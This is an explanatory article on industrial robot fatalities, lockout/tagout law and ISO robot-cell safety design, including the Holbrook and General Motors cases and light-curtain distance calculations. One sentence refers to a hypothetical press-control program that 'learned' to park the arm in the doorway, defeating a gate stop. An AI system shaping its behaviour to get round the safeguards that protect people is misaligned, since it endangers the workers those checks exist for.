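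In a similar accident on 2 December 2024, a robot killed an 18-year-old who was cleaning a sensor inside its enclosure. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, entrance sensors stopped the robot when he went in, but a co-worker who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel.

A manual reset did not prevent this death. The vehicle at the bottling plant restarted because of a sensor reading, but here a person deliberately gave a valid command. Requiring a human decision helps only if the person making it can tell whether the enclosure is empty. A personal lock does not depend on that judgment, because the machine can't restart until the person inside comes out and removes it.

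A robot weld technician in Michigan, aged 38, had such a lock but did not use it. Michigan State University's *Case 318*, an undated summary, says his automotive assembly line stopped often, and each stoppage set off an alarm that a technician had to deal with. Co-workers said a transfer robot, which moved parts to a storage rack, had problems when its sensors failed to detect a part there. He apparently entered through a gate that should have shut down the robots when it opened. He was kneeling in front of the rack when the transfer robot activated and pinned him against a part.

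Co-workers found the gate closed, its interlock key inserted and the cycle in automatic. It is unclear from the summary who closed the gate or why. If the worker had put his lock on the key, nobody could have inserted it to restart the cycle. As at Ajin, getting him out was difficult. His colleagues could not move the robot with its teach pendant (a hand-held control panel), so they unbolted the rack from the floor and pulled it away.

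Michigan's workplace safety regulator cited the company for failures in its lockout procedures, training and annual inspections, and had cited it before for violations of the same rules. The technician's unused lock was therefore part of a wider failure, although the summary doesn't show whether better training would have changed what he did.

### Wanda Holbrook and the robot from the next section

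Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts plant in Michigan, after a robot reached her from a neighbouring section of the line. The fullest account is in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), Judge Hala Jarbou's opinion in a lawsuit over the death in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. The opinion decided several motions before any trial, so its account of the death is the one the parties agreed was most likely, not a finding based on trial testimony.

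The line made trailer hitches in enclosed zones separated by walls that moved up and down. Robots in zone 130 placed parts in holders, called fixtures, in zone 140. The zone 140 robots welded the parts, and a robot in zone 150 took them out. During production, the walls stayed partly lowered so the robots could reach across. To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. This stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the other zones kept running.

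On the day of the accident, a hitch sat crooked in its fixture in zone 140. The robot from zone 150 reached over the wall between the zones, could not pull the hitch out, and stopped while stretched across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150, which shut that zone down. The robot kept the wall from rising, so she had a direct route to zone 140, where she needed to work.

Procedure required her to leave zone 150 and request entry at the door of zone 140. Instead, she climbed over the lowered wall with the robot's teach pendant. Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down. She moved the stuck robot out of the way. The sensors in zone 140 then apparently registered its fixtures as empty, although they still held parts. A part that shifted by four millimetres, or merely rocked, could cause that reading. A robot from zone 130 came in with a new hitch and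 crushed her head against the hitch already there.

As with the forklift, the sensors that controlled the next movement detected objects rather than people, and the repair probably changed their readings. But unlike the forklift's, the fixture sensor's reading was false. A better sensor might have saved Holbrook, but it would not have protected her if the fixture really had been empty while she was beside it.

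Her husband's lawsuit, filed in March 2017, made the broader allegations that the robot should never have entered the section or tried to load a full fixture, and that at least one of the defendants' safety systems or devices had failed, according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*. The account the parties later accepted supports the claim about the full fixture. It does not establish that a safety device failed, because the doors and walls were programmed to respond to a request to enter, and Holbrook made none at zone 140.

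Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* records that a judge cleared one robot maker in 2019 because none of its machines were involved. In 2021 Jarbou dismissed Flex-N-Gate, the Ventra affiliate that had ordered the line, but let the product liability claims continue against Prodomax, which had designed and built the line.

Prodomax argued that Holbrook misused the line by climbing the wall. In Michigan, a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Jarbou held that this misuse was foreseeable because Prodomax had actually foreseen it. Its engineering manager had testified that the walls were there partly to stop people crossing between zones. In zone 150, the lowered wall rose only 37 inches above a raised platform in front of it. Jarbou did not find the design defective and left open the possibility that the line was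 as safe as could reasonably be expected.

Michigan's regulator had focused on the employer's use of lockout. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, which matches Holbrook's death but doesn't name her, reports one serious citation for failing to use lockout when an employee entered to make minor adjustments. CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reports that state inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine, and that regulators proposed a $7,000 fine. But under the plant's procedure, a lock on the zone 150 door would have kept that zone's robots from resuming automatic operation, and the robot that killed Holbrook came from zone 130.

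Within hours of the accident, the line was running a new program that stopped all three zones when any door was opened. This would have protected Holbrook from the moment she entered zone 150, but it also means that a fault in one zone now stops production in the others. Some workers in the Bureau's survey had left their machines on because turning off one conveyor would have shut down an entire production system. The new program protects someone who enters through a door and then takes a shortcut, but it gives workers in a hurry more reason to avoid opening a door at all.

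## Lockout/tagout: making restart impossible while someone is inside

After the deaths of Regina Elsea and Wanda Holbrook, regulators cited both employers for lockout failures. The federal lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, dates from 1 September 1989. Before that, OSHA had lockout provisions only for particular machines, such as cranes, power presses and bakery equipment. For other machines, it mostly relied on employers' general duty to protect workers from serious hazards. If an employer contested a citation under that duty, OSHA had to prove that the hazard was recognised and could cause death or serious harm.

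OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the rule, reports that the United Automobile Workers petitioned for an emergency standard in 1979 and submitted summaries of lockout-related deaths among its members, including 22 since 1974. OSHA declined and spent ten years developing an ordinary rule instead. It expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths and 60,000 injuries a year. The rule covers servicing and maintenance in most industries, but not in construction, agriculture, electric utilities or oil and gas drilling.

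### The procedure step by step

Suppose a worker has to free the crooked blank from the robot-loaded press. Under OSHA's rule, the job would go like this:

1. The worker finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each there is and how to control them. A press may use electricity, compressed air and hydraulic pressure, and someone who knows only about the electricity will leave the other two connected.
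2. The worker tells the operators and anyone working nearby that the press is going out of service. An operator who finds it dead without knowing why may try to get it going again.
3. The worker shuts the machine down in an orderly way, because an abrupt stop can create new hazards, such as a blank falling from the magnetic gripper.
4. The worker opens every switch and closes every valve that feeds the machine. In one death that OSHA describes, a worker was changing the paddles inside an asphalt mixer when a colleague, dusting the control room, bumped a toggle switch. The mixer's door closed on the worker's head. Nobody had cut the power to the switches or the air supply that moved the door.
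5. The worker puts a personal lock on each switch and valve to hold it off. Without the lock, a colleague who finds a switch off can simply turn it on. The lock also identifies its owner.
6. The worker releases or restrains the energy still in the machine, for example by draining the air lines and blocking the raised half of the press. In another of OSHA's cases, two workers had switched off a press brake, which bends sheet metal, ten minutes before they fitted a metal bar to its flywheel to turn it by hand. The flywheel was still moving. They lost control of the bar, which flew across the workplace and killed a colleague on a ladder.
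7. The worker verifies the isolation, usually by trying to start the machine, and then returns the control to "off". If the worker has missed a power supply, the machine moves while nobody is inside.
8. The worker removes the blank.
9. The worker picks up the tools, makes sure the machine is intact and checks that everyone is clear of it.
10. The worker removes the lock and tells the others that it is off before anyone starts the machine.

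The start test in step seven can give false reassurance if the cell door is open, because the interlock keeps the press still even with its power connected. Measuring the voltage avoids this problem.

A lock protects people only from the energy it isolates, so whoever writes the procedure also has to include all the equipment that can reach the place where they work. In another death in OSHA's notice, a worker was removing paper from a waste hogger, a kind of shredder. Someone had shut down the hogger but not the conveyor that fed it. The worker climbed onto the machine, fell onto the moving conveyor and went into the hogger's opening. Holbrook had likewise shut down one zone, but the robot that killed her belonged to another.

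The rule allows one exception to the requirement that workers remove their own locks. If the owner of a lock has gone home, the employer may have it removed after verifying that the owner is not at the facility and making all reasonable efforts to contact them. Before the owner resumes work there, the employer must also make sure they know the lock was removed, so that they don't climb back into a machine they believe is still locked.

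A tag protects people less than a lock does, because it warns them not to operate a switch but doesn't hold the switch in position. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags may create a "false sense of security". If a switch can be locked, an employer who prefers tags must show that the tags, together with extra measures such as removing a valve handle, protect people as well as a lock would. Since January 1990, employers have had to make sure that newly installed or substantially modified machines can be locked.

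Employers must also supply the locks, train their staff and have each procedure inspected at least once a year by an authorised employee other than the person using it. Training was often missing when OSHA wrote the rule. Of the 554 injured workers who answered a question about training in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey, 340 said their employer had provided no lockout instruction.

### Group lockout and test runs

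Individual locks become unwieldy on a large job. Twelve people overhauling a line with five switches and valves would need 60 locks for each person to lock every device. A common solution is a group lockbox. One authorised employee locks the five devices and puts the keys in the box, and each of the twelve workers then puts a personal lock on the box. This takes 17 locks, and nobody can reach the keys until the last worker has finished and removed their lock.

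OSHA requires any group procedure to protect each person as well as a personal lock would. One authorised employee takes primary responsibility for the group and must have a way to find out who is still exposed. When several crews are involved, someone has to coordinate them. Each worker still attaches a personal lock to the group lockbox when starting work and removes it when stopping. The box stays shut as long as one worker's lock is on it, even if the coordinator's list of names is wrong.

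When a job runs past the end of a shift, the rule requires continuous protection throughout the handover. For example, the incoming worker can attach a lock before the outgoing worker removes theirs. If an outside contractor does the work, the contractor and the plant must tell each other about their lockout procedures.

Some repairs need power partway through, to test a part or move it into position. The rule requires workers to first clear away their tools, leave the machine area and remove their locks. Someone then turns on the power and runs the test. Before anyone resumes the repair, the crew must cut the power and repeat the full procedure, including verification.

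This prevents a crew from treating a machine as locked when someone has reconnected part of it for a test, but it can be slow. If a technician needs eight test runs to find an intermittent fault, and removing and reapplying the locks takes five minutes each time, the locks alone add 40 minutes. It also doesn't help a technician who has to watch a powered sensor from close range. That technician must rely on other safeguards, such as a robot's manual mode.

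### Why a stop button does not isolate a machine

In 1989, OSHA refused to accept control circuit devices, such as stop buttons, as isolation because a failed component, a programming error, magnetic interference, an electrical surge or poor maintenance could defeat them. Such devices can stop a machine as quickly as a main switch, but a colleague can restart a machine that still has power. In a case from OSHA's 1989 notice, a trainee was reaching into a flour mixer to clean it when another worker used the wrong switch and turned the mixer on. The trainee died of neck injuries.

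In early accident data, accidental activation appears to have caused more deaths than equipment failure. OSHA reviewed its investigations of 83 deaths between 1974 and 1980 that involved lockout failures, and attributed 29 to accidental activation and seven to equipment failure. A separate analysis of 125 deaths involving fixed machinery between 1974 and 1976 attributed 31 to accidental activation and 21 to equipment failure.

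The first analysis may undercount restarts. When investigators found a machine running, OSHA assumed that the worker had never shut it off, unless the report indicated otherwise. The figures are old, and "equipment failure" can mean any broken part. Still, they suggest that more reliable control circuits would leave a larger problem unsolved unless the design also limited who could restart the machine.

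OSHA's rule allows minor servicing without isolation, and *Relationship of 1910.147, The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard*, also from OSHA, explains the three conditions. The work must happen during normal production. It must be routine, repetitive and integral to production. The employer must also provide effective protection by other means, such as special tools, interlocked guards or a control switch that only the person doing the servicing can operate.

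An operator who adjusts a piece of wood on a table saw with the guard in place is doing production work, which the lockout rule does not cover. If the wood jams and the operator removes the guard to reach in, the job becomes servicing, which normally requires lockout if the saw could start unexpectedly. Lockout may be unnecessary if the operator uses a special tool that keeps their hands away from the blade.

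OSHA makes a similar exception for machines with a plug. A worker can unplug a machine and repair it without a lock if unplugging removes the danger of an unexpected start and the plug stays under that worker's exclusive control. Both exceptions still require that nobody else can put the worker in danger.

### The General Motors case

General Motors brought the most important legal challenge to OSHA's approach. Inspectors visiting its plants in Vandalia and Dayton, Ohio, saw workers servicing three machines that still had power, and OSHA cited the company. General Motors contested the citations before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, whose decision, *General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (1995), describes the machines in detail.

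Each machine stood behind an interlocked gate, and opening the gate shut the machine down. Restarting it took eight to twelve steps. On one machine, someone had to close all the gates and press a start button. The robot then moved to its home position, collected a bushing (a sleeve-shaped part) from a conveyor, turned to a press and dropped the bushing into a funnel. It then fetched a second bushing and a metal piece to hold the bushings, and put these in place at the press. Compressed air started to move the press only after the robot had done all this.

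General Motors argued that anyone servicing the press would notice all this and have time to leave. On another machine, warning bells sounded during the restart. On the third, all twelve steps took place within four feet of the person servicing it. Richard Parry, an engineer and the company's expert, testified that the machines could not start unexpectedly under General Motors' procedures. He also rejected the inspectors' theory that a short circuit could start two of the machines, saying a short would shut down the type of circuit the company used.

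The lockout rule covers servicing in which the "unexpected" start of a machine could injure someone. OSHA interpreted "unexpected" to mean any start the worker had not planned. The commission rejected that interpretation and threw out the citations. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision on 18 July 1996. Judge Norris (1996), in *Reich v. General Motors Corporation*, wrote that the word implied an "element of surprise", which was absent if a machine could not start without first giving notice. OSHA had not disputed the factual findings, so the court did not reconsider whether the warnings were good enough. Norris added that OSHA could change the rule if it wanted broader coverage.

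This is hard to fault as a reading of the text. OSHA had italicized the word in two places, but its interpretation gave the word little effect. Still, a warning protects people much less well than a lock. It works only if the worker notices it, understands it and can get out in time. A worker lying under a conveyor with both hands in a mechanism may expect the machine to start and still be unable to escape. The bushing robot's first movement would serve as a warning, but that same movement could injure someone in its path.

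An injury at one of the three machines shows another weakness. Kaye Lowe was trying to release a jammed ball joint when the robot equipment cycled and hit her forearm with grease, which a hospital had to remove. A union safety representative investigated and concluded that she had followed the correct procedure. Parry said she could not have used the gate, because General Motors' engineers could not make anything move once the gate was open.

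The judge who first heard the case accepted Parry's account and added that the rule would not apply whether or not Lowe had used the gate. The judge reasoned that the restart steps would have warned her if she had used it, and that if she had avoided it, she would have known the machine could start at any time, so the start would not have been unexpected. OSHRC agreed. The second part of this argument is weak, because knowing that a machine might move at any time doesn't tell a worker when it will move, and people who take shortcuts usually do so because they expect it to stay still.

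The commission's chairman, Stuart Weisberg, dissented. He objected that a colleague could remove the protection General Motors relied on, though the rule was supposed to leave control with the person servicing the machine. He thought OSHA had never meant for that person to have to move out of the way when someone else began a restart. He also warned that OSHA lacked the resources to assess every alternative employers might devise. The decision restored some of the burden that the 1989 rule was meant to remove, because OSHA now had to show that each cited machine could start without enough warning.

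OSHA later gave its inspectors 11 factors for judging whether a warning system was adequate. In October 2016 it proposed deleting "unexpected" from the rule, saying these case-by-case assessments had created uncertainty it never intended. In *Why Did OSHA Propose to Remove the Principle of "Unexpected Energization"*, Keller and Heckman, a law firm that argues the employers' side, objected that tens of thousands of facilities relied on control circuits and would lose a great deal of production. The firm was defending circuits that reliably prevent a start, and wrote that it had not advocated relying on warnings that tell workers to evacuate.

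The firm's best example is a 2015 decision about two band saws at ALRO Steel. To start a saw after a blade change, the operator had to take a key from a pocket and unlock the start button. OSHA argued that the control circuit might fail, but its expert had not inspected the saws or studied their wiring diagrams. The company's expert had studied the diagrams. The judge accepted that a failure would either leave the saw off or keep it running, and that an operator who saw it running would know not to begin changing the blade. The decision set no precedent. It concerned a much stronger safeguard than the one at General Motors, because the worker at risk carried the key. OSHA's rule still contains the word "unexpected."

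### When cutting the power erases a robot's memory

OSHA's *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics*, a training exercise based on the General Motors case, describes a practical objection to lockout. An employee enters a robot's cage through an interlocked gate without locking anything out and frees the robot's jammed arm. Doing so trips an electric eye, and the robot cycles and injects grease into the employee's arm. The employer contends that locking out the robot would wipe its memory and require lengthy reprogramming.

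OSHA says difficulty does not excuse an employer from protecting people against an unexpected start. The employer could have rewired the robot so that its memory survived a power cut, or used a second computer to reload the program. OSHA also says the minor servicing exception does not apply, because the robot had stopped producing when the employee went in. The exercise acknowledges that the court ruled against OSHA on whether the rule covered this job, but says such situations will typically be rare.

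The answer makes sense regardless of the legal dispute. If every lockout requires an hour of reprogramming, workers will have a strong reason to leave the power on. Changing the robot so that it keeps its programs without power permanently removes the need to reprogram. The change has to come before a jam, because a worker clearing one cannot redesign the robot's memory. The objection that lockout erases programs was still around in 2019, when OSHA listed avoiding program loss among the claimed benefits of control circuit devices.

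### Nucor's trapped key

In April 2016, six months before it proposed deleting "unexpected" from its lockout standard, OSHA approved a control circuit as a substitute for lockout at Nucor Steel Connecticut, which makes wire rod and coiled reinforcing bar. The approval was a permanent variance, which lets one employer depart from a rule if it provides equivalent protection. It covered only grinding the rolls on a mill stand. According to Keller and Heckman, the process took two years.

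Nucor used a trapped-key system, in which a lock holds the key while the machine can run. Taking the key out prevents a restart until someone puts it back. The key went into a group lockbox, and workers controlled it through the same kind of procedure they would use for padlocks. Safety relays monitored the system and signalled any faults to the operators.

OSHA assessed the system as a whole. It found that the exposed workers kept personal control of the key, could check that the machine was off by trying to start it, and were easy to identify before a restart. It also considered internal failures, such as relay contacts welding together. OSHA concluded that such a failure would not become critical without alerting the workers, and that the system would default to a safe mode. It judged the system to be as hard to bypass as full lockout.

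Nucor and General Motors both relied on control circuits, but the two arrangements put workers in very different positions:

| | Personal padlock | General Motors gate | Nucor key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can allow a restart | The owner of the lock | Anyone who closes the gates and completes the start sequence | The workers whose locks hold the key in the box |
| How workers check that the machine is off | They try to start it or test for power | They rely on the open gate having stopped it | They try to start it |
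| What workers must do if a colleague tries to restart it | Nothing | Notice the warning and leave | Nothing |

The variance therefore keeps most of what makes lockout effective without requiring the same hardware. Its remaining weakness is technical, because Nucor's system depends on working relays and fault detection, whereas a padlocked switch leaves a physical gap in the circuit. Engineers can test whether the system works for one machine and one task, as OSHA did, but the result is weak evidence about a different machine with a similar key.

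### The unfinished revision

The Nucor review led OSHA to consider allowing control circuits more widely. In May 2019, the agency published a request for information asking employers, workers and engineers when such devices would be safe. OSHA thought they suited jobs, such as setting up a machine, that fell outside the minor servicing exception but did not involve taking a machine apart or entering a place that was hard to leave quickly.

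In several of its questions, OSHA returned to the criteria it had used for Nucor. It asked how a device would leave workers in control of their own safety, how they would verify that the energy was off, and how the system would account for everyone before a restart. It also asked whether a fault could create a danger while the system still indicated that conditions were safe, and whether to require a minimum performance level, ISO's measure of how reliably a control system performs a safety function.

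The request also covered robots. OSHA had written its earlier guidance for large arms that stayed behind a barrier, but newer robots might move around, work beside people or be worn as exoskeletons. OSHA asked about new risks from this closer contact and about ways to protect robot software from malware and tampering. Someone who attacks a robot's software can't restore power that a padlock holds off, but if software also performs the isolation, the same attack might defeat both the robot's normal controls and the protection for the person repairing it.

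By then, the voluntary standard behind the 1989 rule had changed. OSHA had based the rule mainly on the 1982 edition of ANSI Z244.1, from the American National Standards Institute. The 2016 edition keeps lockout as the primary method but also permits "alternative methods". An employer must first show that an alternative is justified and will protect people effectively, and must assess and document the risks.

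The committee responsible for the standard identified several situations in which alternatives to conventional lockout might help. Lockout may not be feasible, the task may need power, repeatedly operating an isolating switch can add risk, and some equipment needs energy to stay in a safe state. The last case is the strongest argument against relying on isolation for every intervention. Emptying the magnetic gripper before isolation solves the problem at the press, but other processes may not have a similar step.

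OSHA has been slow to decide how much of this to adopt. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) lists a proposed lockout update for November 2025. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the agenda of 3 July 2026 scheduled the proposal, which would probably cover computer-based controls, for November 2026. The same article reports that lockout was OSHA's fourth most frequently cited standard in the 2025 fiscal year.

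SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* reproduces the agenda entry, in which OSHA classifies the revision as deregulatory and argues that the present rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation". OSHA also says that modernising the rule may protect workers more effectively, but lists the risks, costs and benefits as still under development. The proposal does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. For now, an employer who wants to use a control circuit instead of lockout must fit the job into an existing exception, obtain a variance as Nucor did, or be ready to argue that the machine cannot start unexpectedly.

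## The safeguarded robot cell under ISO 10218

When a job is too brief for lockout or needs the power on, the robot cell's control system must keep the arm still or slow. The worker's safety then depends on how well engineers designed that system.

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for safeguarded robot cells. Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for manufacturers, while Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell. Roberta Nelson Shea, who convened the working group that revised the standard, points out in *Machine Design* that Part 2 also applies to a plant that buys the equipment and assembles the cell itself. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how a cell built to the standard's 2011 edition works in practice. The 2025 edition of the standard replaced the 2011 one but kept the basic arrangement.

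### Entering and leaving through the gate

When the worker at the robot-loaded press opens the gate to free a crooked blank, a switch on the gate triggers a protective stop through a robot input separate from the one for the emergency stop. The arm has to be at rest before the worker can reach it, and designers assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm needs one second to stop and works one metre from the gate, the worker could reach it while it is still moving. The designer then has to add guard locking, which keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed.

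Designers must also decide what the lock does in a power cut. A lock that opens without power could let someone in while machinery is still coming to a stop. One that stays shut prevents this, but people then need an emergency release to get in. Where someone could become trapped inside, DGUV says it must be possible to open the gate from within.

Closing the gate must not restart the arm, because someone may still be in the cell. A person outside has to press a reset button, which clears the stop and allows the arm to be started. The button must be out of reach from inside the cell, in a place with a good view of the hazardous movements. The control system must detect when the button has stuck or someone has deliberately fixed it in place. The manual must also include an instruction for whoever presses the button to make sure nobody is inside.

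This still depends on what that person can see. The co-worker who reset the machine did not know the 18-year-old was inside. Placing the reset button where the co-worker could see into the enclosure might have saved the 18-year-old, but only if no equipment hid him.

For cells with blind spots, DGUV suggests windows, mirrors or several reset buttons that someone must press in turn. Sloping metal sheets can make it impossible to stand in a hidden corner, and floor mats or laser scanners can detect a person there. Large car-body plants have too many obstructions for sensors to cover everything, so they use gate switches that accept a personal lock, which lets each worker who enters prevent a restart.

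DGUV advises against relying on start-up warnings, though the standard allows them as an additional measure. Employees find the sounds and lights annoying, and when these accompany every ordinary restart, people eventually stop noticing them or disable them. This is a practical objection to the warnings General Motors relied on in its dispute with OSHA.

A cell does not need a reset if it is too small for anyone to be inside unnoticed. DGUV gives limits taken from presses: a workspace no more than 600 mm high and 1,000 mm deep, with no gap wider than 75 mm where a person could stand. In such a cell, the next cycle may begin as soon as the gate closes.

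### Working inside with the power on

A technician uses manual mode to teach the robot a new position or to find a fault that appears only under power. The standard requires a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, although access codes may replace the selector. According to ANSI's article on the new edition, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, each position must allow only one operating mode. A technician who takes the key into the cell therefore prevents a colleague from switching the robot back to automatic.

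In manual mode, the point where the tool attaches to the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. OSHA guidance from 1987 attributes this limit to a 1986 American standard. At that speed the arm takes two seconds to travel half a metre, so a person standing in the open can usually step aside. DGUV says this generally leaves only a danger of being bumped, but calls for a lower speed where the arm could crush someone against a fixture.

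The slow speed also gives the technician time to correct mistakes. OSHA describes a common one, in which a technician commands the robot to move left but it moves to the technician's right. This can happen when the robot is mounted overhead.

The technician holds the three-position enabling device throughout. It stops the robot when released or clenched, because a frightened person may do either. Relaxing a clenched hand back to the middle position must not enable movement again. Older devices had only two positions, so clenching one in panic kept the robot moving. Robots built since the first edition of Part 1 took effect in February 2007 must use the three-position type.

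To move the robot, the technician must hold down a separate button, which DGUV calls the hold-to-run control, while keeping the enabling device in its middle position. This button does not have to meet the same reliability requirements as the enabling device. If it has failed in the "on" state, the robot can start as soon as the technician squeezes the enabling device to the middle position. The technician could still stop the robot by letting go of the enabling device, but would have no warning before it moved. DGUV wants training courses to mention this risk.

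The person inside also has to keep control of the robot. OSHA's manual defines a single point of control as an arrangement in which only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. This prevents a colleague at the control panel from starting the robot, but only for the equipment that the arrangement covers. Wanda Holbrook had a teach pendant, but the robot that killed her came from another zone. An enabling device can also hold neighbouring machines still if the designer connects them to it. DGUV assumes that only the programmer is in the danger area. Anyone else who has to be there needs their own protection, such as a second enabling device.

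Some faults don't show up at low speed, so the standard includes a manual high-speed mode, in which the arm can move as fast as in production while the technician holds both controls. The technician has to select the high speed separately, and the selection lapses if nobody presses the enabling device for five minutes. The layout must give the technician at least half a metre of clearance from the robot. DGUV warns that using this mode on several robots in one cell is very risky where their ranges overlap.

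Technicians may defeat a cell's gate switch if they have no approved way to watch the process under real conditions. DGUV gives the example of a customer who starts to demand better seams from a welding cell built without an observation function. It considers adding the function a safety improvement because people then have no reason to bypass the safeguards.

### Three categories of stop

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the motors' power:

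| Category | What happens | Use as a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and mechanical brakes stop the arm | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to rest under control, and then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to rest and the power stays on | Only with additional measures, such as monitoring that the arm stays still |

Cutting the power at once doesn't depend on the drive electronics, but the hard braking wears out the brakes, which makes later stops less safe. A category 1 stop avoids this wear, but the electronics could fail at the moment someone opens the gate, and the arm might then coast or even speed up. DGUV considers this unlikely, partly because the same electronics run during production, when a fault would probably show up. As a backup, a timer cuts the power after a set interval whatever the arm is doing. Some newer control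 systems also check during the stop that the arm is slowing as it should.

Category 2 suits frequent short visits, because the robot can resume quickly. OSHA describes a version in which sensors keep detecting the people in the space and any movement of the arm triggers an immediate stop. Once everyone has left, the robot may resume without a reset.

The driverless forklift in Washington State also resumed without a reset, but its sensor did not cover the space under the forks. An automatic restart is acceptable only if the sensors cover every place where a person could be.

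Emergency stops use category 0 or 1. Every teach pendant must have a red emergency stop button on a yellow background. This creates a hazard when a plant moves one pendant between several robots, because the button does nothing when the pendant is unplugged. DGUV says plants must store unplugged pendants where nobody will press the inactive button by mistake.

The cell therefore guards against unexpected start-up in several places. Closing the gate, pressing reset and releasing the emergency stop each remove one obstacle to a start, but none of them starts the machine. ISO's start-up standard accepts this kind of automatic protection for frequent short visits. For longer repairs, the technician still needs to lock out the machine.

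### How reliable the stop has to be

All of these functions depend on switches, relays and processors, which can fail. ISO 13849-1 rates each safety function by its performance level, from a to e. The level depends mainly on how often the function would suffer a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves it unable to act when someone needs it:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
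|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to about 330,000 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million to 100 million |

To choose a level, a designer considers how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. Level d applies when a robot could cause permanent injury and people are often exposed to it but have some chance of avoiding it. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required level d and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. This usually means two channels that check each other, so that one can still stop the arm if the other fails.

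DGUV works through the calculation for a maintenance gate. A dangerous failure of the gate switch, the safety controller that reads it or the robot's stop function defeats the protection, so the engineer adds their failure rates. The switch contributes 1.01 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the controller 0.1 and the robot 1.0. The total is 2.11, or one dangerous failure per 4.7 million hours, which is well within level d.

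DGUV's cell runs 16 hours a day, 300 days a year. At that rate of use, its gate function would fail dangerously once in almost 1,000 years on average, and a company with 1,000 such cells should expect about one dangerous failure a year. The estimate is cautious because the standard's method caps the switch's average time to a dangerous failure at 100 years, while the manufacturer's data would give 6,250. A failure injures nobody unless someone relies on the gate before the fault is found, but people in DGUV's example open the gate once an hour, so that could happen quickly.

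The calculation covers only equipment failures, not a worker who climbs over the fence or a colleague who presses reset too soon. A higher performance level would not have saved the Michigan mold setter, because he never triggered the safety devices. A good performance level means that the gate switch will almost certainly work when someone opens the gate, but the layout of the cell has to ensure that people use the gate.

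The numbers also depend on how people use the equipment. An emergency stop button has a single mechanism, so it can't have two fully independent channels. Engineers are allowed to assume that the mechanism won't fail during its first 6,500 operations. Over 20 years, that allows 325 operations a year, or about one a day. A plant that used the button to stop the robot at the end of each of three daily shifts, 300 days a year, would exceed the limit in a little over seven years.

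### Why safety is separate from the task program

The task program controls when the arm picks up a blank and where it puts it. According to DGUV, such a program normally doesn't meet the requirements for a safety function, so an independent two-channel system must be able to override it. At the press, the safety system stops the arm if the gate is open, even if the task program commands the next movement.

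This separation is also practical because plants change task programs often. A new part may need a new path, and a technician may adjust a position several times in one shift. If the same code protected people, someone would have to prove its safety again after each change. With a separate safety system, an error in the task program can ruin a part or damage the press, but it can't keep the robot running while the gate is open.

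Engineers long thought a full safety system for a robot's movements would take too much effort to justify. More powerful microprocessors changed that, and most manufacturers now offer safety functions that monitor the arm's speed, range and standstill. In the hypothetical case of the press software that learned to rest the arm across the doorway, a range limit could keep the arm out of the doorway, as long as the software could not change the limit. Stopping the arm when the gate opened would not help, because the arm would already be in the way.

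### How far away a light curtain must be

A light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something breaks them, offers no physical resistance. The designer has to place it far enough from the hazard that the machine stops before a person gets there. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 uses this formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance in millimetres, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when someone breaks a beam until the machine is at rest. C allows for how far a hand can get past the beams before the curtain detects it.

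Suppose T is 0.3 seconds and C is 128 mm. The designer first uses 2,000 mm per second, the speed of a moving hand:

S = 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 mm

Because the result is more than 500 mm, the standard allows a second calculation with 1,600 mm per second, which is walking speed:

S = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm

The curtain can therefore be 608 mm from the hazard. The lower speed is presumably reasonable because someone that far away has to move their body forward as well as their hand. The second result can't go below 500 mm. With a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the two calculations give 528 mm and 448 mm, so the designer has to use 500 mm.

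The required distance depends heavily on the stopping time. If worn brakes lengthened the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the required distance would grow to 768 mm, and a curtain installed at 608 mm would be 160 mm too close, even though it would look no different. OSHA advises employers to keep checking the stopping performance and the safety distances after installation.

ISO published a new edition of the standard in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

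S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

The rules for the two speeds and the 500 mm minimum are the same. D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If D<sub>DS</sub> is 128 mm and Z is zero, the distance is still 608 mm. A Z of 50 mm would make it 658 mm.

To set D<sub>DS</sub>, the designer now has to consider whether a person could reach over, through or under the curtain, and use the largest allowance. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze says the allowance for reaching over can be as much as 1,200 mm. In the example, that would increase the distance from 608 mm to 1,680 mm. A taller curtain may need much less floor space than a low one.

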